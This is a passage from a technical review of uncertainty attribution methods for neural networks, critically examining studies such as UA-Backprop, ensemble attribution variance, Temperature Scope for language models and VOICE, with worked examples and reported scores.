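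Passing the uncertainty through the classes and logits before attributing it to the input does not always improve the score. An ablation tested these stages of UA-Backprop separately from its usual logit maps by using integrated gradients to produce the maps. Adding the stages to integrated gradients raised the score on MNIST from 0.434 to 0.611 but lowered it on SVHN from 0.649 to 0.529.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could locate a known source of uncertainty. They replaced a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in each image with the corresponding patch from another image and kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most. They then looked for the patch by placing a box where the average attribution was highest. UA-Backprop did best but found the patch in only 26% of the images, compared with 23% for FullGrad and 8% for integrated gradients. Searching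 with a box favours smooth maps over scattered ones, which gives FullGrad and methods built on it an advantage.

The clearest advantage is speed. UA-Backprop took 0.46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4 seconds for Blur IG and 18 for CLUE.

#### Acting on the maps

Wang and colleagues also used the maps to retrain networks on small training sets of 500 to 4,000 images. They computed the weights $(1 - A)A$ from a map $A$ and used them to strengthen parts of the network's last feature maps. This was meant to give less weight to both the most problematic regions and the irrelevant background.

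Averaged over four datasets, accuracy rose from 48.8% without the weights to 51.4% with maps from UA-Backprop and 50.7% with maps from integrated gradients. The gain with UA-Backprop is 2.7 percentage points, though the paper calls it a 6% improvement. Nearly all of it came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where accuracy rose by between 4 and 5 points each. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 1,000, accuracy was higher with maps from integrated gradients (58.4%) than with maps from UA-Backprop (57.6%).

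It is unclear why this works. The method first normalizes each map with a softmax. If that softmax covers the whole image, hardly any pixel has a value above one half, and below one half $(1 - A)A$ grows with $A$. The weights would then strengthen the most uncertain regions instead of weakening them. A control with random maps would show whether the content of the maps matters, but Wang and colleagues ran that control only for the blurring test.

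### What blurring tests measure

The two papers' results for the same methods differ widely. On MNIST at 5%, CLUE lowers the uncertainty by 29% in the tests by Perez and colleagues and by 87% in those by Wang and colleagues. The figures for Blur IG are 10% and 52%. One team measured the entropy of a single network, and the other measured the epistemic uncertainty of five. For the blur, Perez and colleagues used the weakest strength that made fully blurred images as uncertain as possible, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the strength that left each image with the least uncertainty.

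Blurring part of a photograph to remove a source of uncertainty can also add uncertainty, because a smudged photograph is unusual. Both teams' scores partly hide this, because they record the largest fall in uncertainty so far and ignore any later rise.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, consider this a basic limitation of tests that delete features. They compared several tests on uncertainty maps for MNIST and for a wine dataset with 11 measured properties. Their maps follow a method by Bley and colleagues, which computes attributions for every member of an ensemble and takes each feature's variance across the members. The method requires completeness and linearity, so it can use integrated gradients but not LIME or sampled Shapley values.

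The variances of the feature attributions do not generally add up to the variance of the prediction, because the attributions can covary across networks. If two networks have the same baseline output and give two features attributions of (2, 1) and (1, 2), each feature's attribution has a variance of 0.25. Both pairs sum to 3, so the networks make the same prediction and its variance is 0. The covariance between the two features' attributions is −0.25, and it counts twice, which cancels the two variances.

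In theory, LIME should do worse than integrated gradients here, so a good test should show a difference. The deletion test on the wine data barely did, with scores of 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.95 for LIME, where lower is better. Repeating the calculation with other random seeds separated them clearly, as the correlation between feature rankings across seeds was 0.98 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for LIME.

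Schiller and colleagues also deliberately added uncertainty to the inputs. For each wine, they moved one property four standard deviations above its mean and checked whether it rose in the uncertainty ranking. The property usually rose with integrated gradients and usually fell with LIME. On MNIST, they inverted small image patches, which on average fell in the ranking with every method tested. Either the maps miss such changes or inverting a patch is a poor way to add uncertainty, and the experiment doesn't show which.

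Results also varied widely from image to image. In the deletion test on MNIST, different methods' scores for the same images had a correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.82 on the wine data. The evaluation used two datasets and 100 samples in each of five rounds, so these figures are better grounds for caution about the tests than for ranking the methods.

Introducing a known source of uncertainty is probably the best available way to check uncertainty attributions, but the check can rely on a wrong assumption. Schiller and colleagues recount that one earlier study assumed that features that cause uncertainty should count against the prediction. This can fail when, for example, a house is unusually large, because its size may be the main reason both for a high price estimate and for doubting that estimate.

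### Other measures of uncertainty

For models that predict a quantity, the uncertainty is usually a variance or the width of an interval. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that corrects gyroscope readings and also predicts the logarithm of its own error variance. For both outputs, the gyroscope's y-axis received the largest attribution and the star tracker received almost none, so the uncertainty map largely repeated the prediction map. The logarithm of a variance also has no lowest value, so the integration path cannot start from a point of zero uncertainty.

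In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) use Shapley-type values, which need no gradients, to divide the width of a conformal prediction interval among the input features. Such an interval is built to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) covers models with several outputs. It divides the entropy to separate a feature's effect on each output's uncertainty from its effect on how the outputs depend on each other.

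Some methods calculate uncertainty feature by feature, so they don't have to divide a single number among the features afterward. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty as the total error in reconstructing the features of a patient's record. Each feature's error is its attribution, so the method needs no baseline or path.

### Language models

For a language model, it is less clear which uncertainty to attribute to the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists uncertainty about single tokens, whole sequences and the correctness of the answer as possible targets. The entropy of the next token is the easiest to compute, but it can be high even when almost all the probability is on one answer, because the response could begin with either "Paris" or "The capital".

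*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast approximation called Temperature Scope. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state, a vector $y$, by a fixed matrix. Making $y$ longer without changing its direction scales up all the logits, just as a lower temperature would, and lowers the entropy. Temperature Scope scores each prompt token by the size of the gradient of $y$'s length with respect to that token's embedding. This needs one backward pass and no baseline, but the scores have no sign and don't sum to a meaningful total.

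Liu and colleagues prove that the scores rank tokens in the same order as the entropy's own gradient if the direction of $y$ stays fixed, but real tokens change the direction too. For example, if $y$ has two entries and these are themselves the logits, then $(3, 0)$ and $(2.12, 2.12)$ have the same length but entropies of 0.19 and 0.69. Temperature Scope would miss a token that changed one into the other.

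The scores were tested by replacing the top-ranked tokens with zeros in six open models of up to 4 billion parameters, on a word-prediction task and a translation task. Temperature Scope beat integrated gradients in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, all except translation with Gemma-3 4B. However, the test measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell, not how the entropy changed. It therefore shows that the scores find tokens that influence the prediction, but doesn't establish whether those tokens make the model uncertain.

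Integrated gradients also needs a baseline that means "no information", which most language models lack. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary models are never trained to treat a row of zeros or a padding token as missing text. The paper's model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask is a meaningful baseline. That helps when the target is a logit. When the target is entropy, it would probably bring back the problem of the black image, because the model's next-word prediction should have high entropy when the input is all masks, and the attributions would again mostly show what lowered it.

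*U-Space* (2026) measures uncertainty by projecting the hidden state at each token onto a few directions associated with uncertainty. The resulting map shows at which token in a chain of reasoning the uncertainty arises, but not how much each word of the prompt contributes to it.

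## Variation in attributions and what it reveals about a prediction

Repeating an attribution calculation under slightly different conditions can change the result. This variation, called explanation uncertainty, can come from a second training run, dropout sampling, or a little noise in the input. It doesn't include the noise that an attribution accumulates along its integration path, because that noise is the same every time.

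Some researchers treat unstable attributions as a sign that the prediction is uncertain. Whether that is right depends on how variation in the attributions relates to variation in the output.

### Measuring the variation

Suppose that $M$ networks give feature $i$ the attributions $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,M}$. Their mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation are

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m a_{i,m}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_{i,m} - \bar a_i)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_i = \frac{s_i}{|\bar a_i|}$$

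Three versions of the toy fruit classifier have different formulas for the apple logit and the same formulas for pear and plum. These are their attributions for the ordinary fruit, $(1, 1)$, with a zero baseline:

| Apple logit | Weight | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $0.5x_1 + 2.5x_2$ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $3.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 1.22 |
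| Coefficient of variation | 0.61 | 1.22 |

All three networks give this fruit an apple logit of 3 and a confidence of 84%, but their attributions differ on which feature matters more. This can happen when weight and sugar are strongly correlated in the training data. For an unusual fruit, $(1.5, 0.5)$, the apple logits are 3.5, 2 and 5. The unstable attributions at $(1, 1)$ therefore reveal that the networks' predictions differ for other fruits.

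With a complete method, if all networks give every feature the same attribution, their outputs can differ only as much as their baseline outputs do. Disagreement about the output therefore always shows up in the attributions or the baseline outputs. Attributions can still vary without the output varying, as in the fruit example, where the variations in weight and sugar cancel through the covariances that *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) uses to explain an ensemble's variance.

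The coefficient of variation is also unreliable for unimportant features. If two networks give a feature attributions of 0.1 and −0.08, the coefficient is 9, although the feature hardly matters to either. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) points out that nobody knows how low the variance must be for an attribution to be trustworthy. It proposes reporting that one feature matters more than another only if all good models agree. The three fruit classifiers don't agree on any order, but you can't see this from the mean attributions of 2 and 1.

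### Different training runs

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much heat maps depend on randomness in training. They trained 30 copies of each network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The 30 ResNet-18 networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had similar accuracies, from 87.4% to 89.1%.

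For each image they computed a signal-to-noise ratio. It divides the length of the mean map (the square root of its sum of squares) by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that changes between training runs is larger than the part that stays. The fruit example has a ratio of 1.29. These are averages over validation images:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Imagenette, ResNet-101 |
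|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 1.59 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Integrated gradients is more stable than the plain gradient but stays below 1 throughout. The ranking does not measure quality. Woerl and colleagues note about SHAP that a method that picks out exactly the features a network uses may also expose more of the differences between networks. GradCAM's maps are coarse, which probably hides some of those differences.

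The starting weights account for only part of the variation. When they stayed fixed and only the other random choices in training varied, the ratio for plain gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83. In tests on small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers and ReLU units lowered it.

Averaging the maps of $n$ networks raises the ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. With 30 networks the factor is 5.5, which would raise the ratio for integrated gradients on Imagenette with ResNet-18 from 0.70 to about 3.8. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that attributions varied between networks that differed only in the random seed, and that simple ensembling doubled their agreement on average.

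Whether the variation is an error depends on what the maps are for. Woerl and colleagues want to use trained classifiers to learn about the world, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour responds to treatment. For that purpose, anything that changes with the starting weights is noise. But someone auditing a single deployed network wants to know what that network does, and each of the 30 maps may accurately describe its own network. Because integrated gradients is linear, the average map is the exact attribution for an ensemble that averages the networks' logits, but it may not describe any single network well.

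### Sampled models and a suspiciously stable method

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, built a general procedure for measuring explanation uncertainty:

1. Train a model with a method that yields many predictions for one input.
2. Compute an attribution map for each prediction.
3. Calculate the mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation for each feature.

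They compared four ways of getting many predictions: ensembles, dropout sampling, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units) and Flipout (which draws the weights from a learned distribution). On two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FER+ (facial expressions), they combined each with integrated gradients and guided back-propagation. On a table of Californian house prices they used guided back-propagation and LIME, so they did not test integrated gradients on tabular data.

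They conclude that guided back-propagation gives the most certain explanations, whichever way one samples the models. The evidence for this is mainly a visual comparison of heat maps for a truck and a surprised face. They also ran insertion and deletion tests on the mean maps. Averaging their results over the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives these areas under the curves, where a good map has high insertion and low deletion scores:

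| Source of models | Insertion, guided back-propagation | Insertion, IG | Deletion, guided back-propagation | Deletion, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| DropConnect | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Flipout | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

With all four, guided back-propagation does better at deletion and integrated gradients does slightly better at insertion. Flipout has the best averages, but comparing the rows is risky because they come from differently trained models. The results for facial expressions showed no consistent pattern.

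When Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro ranked the pixels by the standard deviation of their attributions instead of the mean, the scores hardly changed. For integrated gradients with an ensemble, the deletion score improved from 0.61 to 0.57. This suggests that the pixels whose attributions vary most are largely the ones with large attributions, so a high standard deviation alone is a poor reason to distrust a pixel's attribution.

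Guided back-propagation may also be stable because its maps depend too little on the network. An edge detector that ignores the network would produce the same map for every model, with a standard deviation of zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested for this problem by randomizing networks' weights or training labels, and found that some convincing heat maps were insensitive to the model and the data. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), guided back-propagation failed both tests but passed a later version based on different causal reasoning.

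In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted the tests to explanations with uncertainty estimates. Ensembles seemed to pass consistently with guided back-propagation, integrated gradients and LIME. This is somewhat reassuring, but a method that responds to complete randomization can still be insensitive to the smaller differences between two well-trained networks.

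### Small changes to the input

Bhusal and colleagues studied how training affects the stability of attributions when the input changes. For the one-layer model $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$ with baseline $x'$, they prove that moving the input from $x$ to $\tilde x$ changes the integrated gradients by at most

$$\Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - x'\|\Big)\,\|\tilde x - x\|$$

Here $\sup$ denotes the largest value that the slope $H'$ or the curvature $H''$ can take. The first term equals the limit on how much the output can change. The second term comes from curvature and allows attributions to change more than the output does.

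Bhusal and colleagues then tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. One version of the network also blurred its feature maps slightly after the first block of layers. The researchers added noise to test images without changing the predicted class, and compared the heat maps before and after. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets, adversarial training made them more stable, and blurring helped further.

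A different measure pointed the other way. Relative output stability divides the relative change in the attributions by the change in the logits, and takes the worst case among nearby inputs. Lower is better. The table gives its values for integrated gradients along with the networks' accuracy on ordinary images:

| Training | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.26 (89.9%) | 4.25 (90.9%) | 5.56 (96.3%) |
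| Adversarial | 9.19 (79.9%) | 4.48 (80.5%) | 5.60 (70.8%) |
| Adversarial with blurring | 8.56 (80.3%) | 4.36 (80.8%) | 5.57 (66.6%) |

Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a drawback of adversarial training that blurring partly corrects. The differences are small except on FashionMNIST. Another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for CIFAR-10, which would be better than the result for ordinary training.

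The measure itself may explain some of the drawback of adversarial training. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's attributions by 40% and its logits by 0.10, so the ratio is 4. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 20% and 0.04, the ratio rises to 5 even though the attributions are steadier. Adversarial training also makes the maps sparser, so more attributions are near zero, where relative changes are large.

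All the test images were ones that every network classified correctly, so the experiment can't show whether unstable attributions go with mistakes.

### From an unstable attribution to an uncertain prediction

Woerl and colleagues looked for such a link using plain gradients on Imagenette and found no correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio of an image's map and the quality of its prediction. They mention this in a single sentence, without a figure, and didn't repeat the check for integrated gradients.

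*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, by Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, seems to find a link. They trained ensembles of small networks and of decision trees on tables about income, criminal reoffending and breast cancer, with each member learning from a different random part of the training data. They then compared the variance of the attributions for "out-of-distribution" rows and other rows. On the income data, the average variance of integrated gradients was 0.0465 for the out-of-distribution rows and 0.0200 for the others. On the reoffending data, it was about four times as high for the out-of-distribution rows as for the others.

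But these rows come from the same datasets as all the others. Shaikhina and colleagues call a row out-of-distribution if the ensemble's predictions for it are outliers in their disagreement or lack of confidence. Completeness implies that networks with different outputs will usually have different attributions too, so much of the result follows from how they chose the groups. The effect also doesn't always appear. When they applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients, the variance for the income data was 20.0 for the uncertain rows and 20.4 for the others.

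The study also reports that explanations for uncertain rows are worse in other ways, but for integrated gradients on the income data, the differences were tiny. The entropy of the attributions was 1.55 for uncertain rows and 1.53 for the others, and the attributions' average correlation with the effect of removing features was 0.00 in both groups. The suggestion that attribution variance can detect unfamiliar data remains untested, and the study doesn't measure whether attribution variance correlates with errors.

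The computation is hard to justify without such a test. The variance took roughly 50 to 60 networks to stabilize. With 50 networks and 50 integration steps, computing the attributions for one input takes 2,500 forward and backward passes, while measuring how much the same networks' predictions disagree takes 50 forward passes.

Mikriukov and colleagues relate explanation stability to epistemic uncertainty more directly. They altered inputs with increasing strength and found that explanations became less stable as epistemic uncertainty grew, in nearly all combinations of dataset, model and method. However, they calculated a rank correlation across the strengths. Any two quantities that rise at every step have a perfect rank correlation, even if they are related only because both respond to the alteration. The result therefore doesn't show that, among equally altered inputs, those with less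 stable explanations have higher epistemic uncertainty.

#### VOICE

*VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) measures variation within a single network. It uses contrastive maps, which are heat maps that show why the network predicted one class rather than some other class $Q$. VOICE computes one contrastive map for every $Q$ with a probability above 0.00001, by differentiating the loss that the network would have if $Q$ were the correct label. Each pixel's uncertainty is the variance of its values across these maps.

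For plain gradients, this simplifies. The gradient of the loss for $Q$ is

$$\sum_c p_c \nabla z_c - \nabla z_Q$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The sum is the same for every $Q$, so it drops out of the variance. What remains is how much the gradients of the logits differ among the classes that the network hasn't ruled out. An unconfident prediction usually leaves more classes in play, so softmax confidence affects the result through the choice of classes.

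Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured how uncertainty maps relate to prediction errors. They ran 500 ImageNet photographs through six networks, with four attribution methods that didn't include integrated gradients. One score was the overlap between the ordinary heat map and the uncertainty map. For VGG-16 with GradCAM, it averaged 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. The overlap was higher for wrong predictions in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and method. The two exceptions involved the Swin transformer, the most accurate and most modern of the networks. A second score, the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation across pixels, was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations.

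This is the best evidence that explanations vary more when predictions are wrong, but it consists of differences between averages. Without the spread of individual scores or an AUROC, one can't tell how well VOICE would identify wrong predictions. The comparison also doesn't control for softmax confidence, which by itself separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

The evidence that VOICE behaves like *epistemic* uncertainty is weaker. It comes from plots of both scores and the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) for CIFAR-10 images at five levels of corruption. The curves look alike for blur and reduced contrast but diverge for JPEG compression. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and all the curves change as the same corruption increases. The log-likelihood also falls when an image is ambiguous, so it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

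### What a stable attribution doesn't prove

As the oversized fruit example showed, an attribution can be stable under noise even when the prediction is wrong. The same can happen across training runs. If all the training photographs of horses carry a watermark, thirty networks may all learn to rely on it. Their attributions will then agree even though they all misclassify a watermarked car as a horse.

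Stability can also make people trust a network for the wrong reason. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students plain-gradient maps from the three kinds of network, without saying which was which, and asked whether the explanation made them trust the classification. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 2.0 for ordinary training, 3.1 for adversarial training and 3.1 for adversarial training with blurring. Adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better, but they make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images from FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets used in the test.
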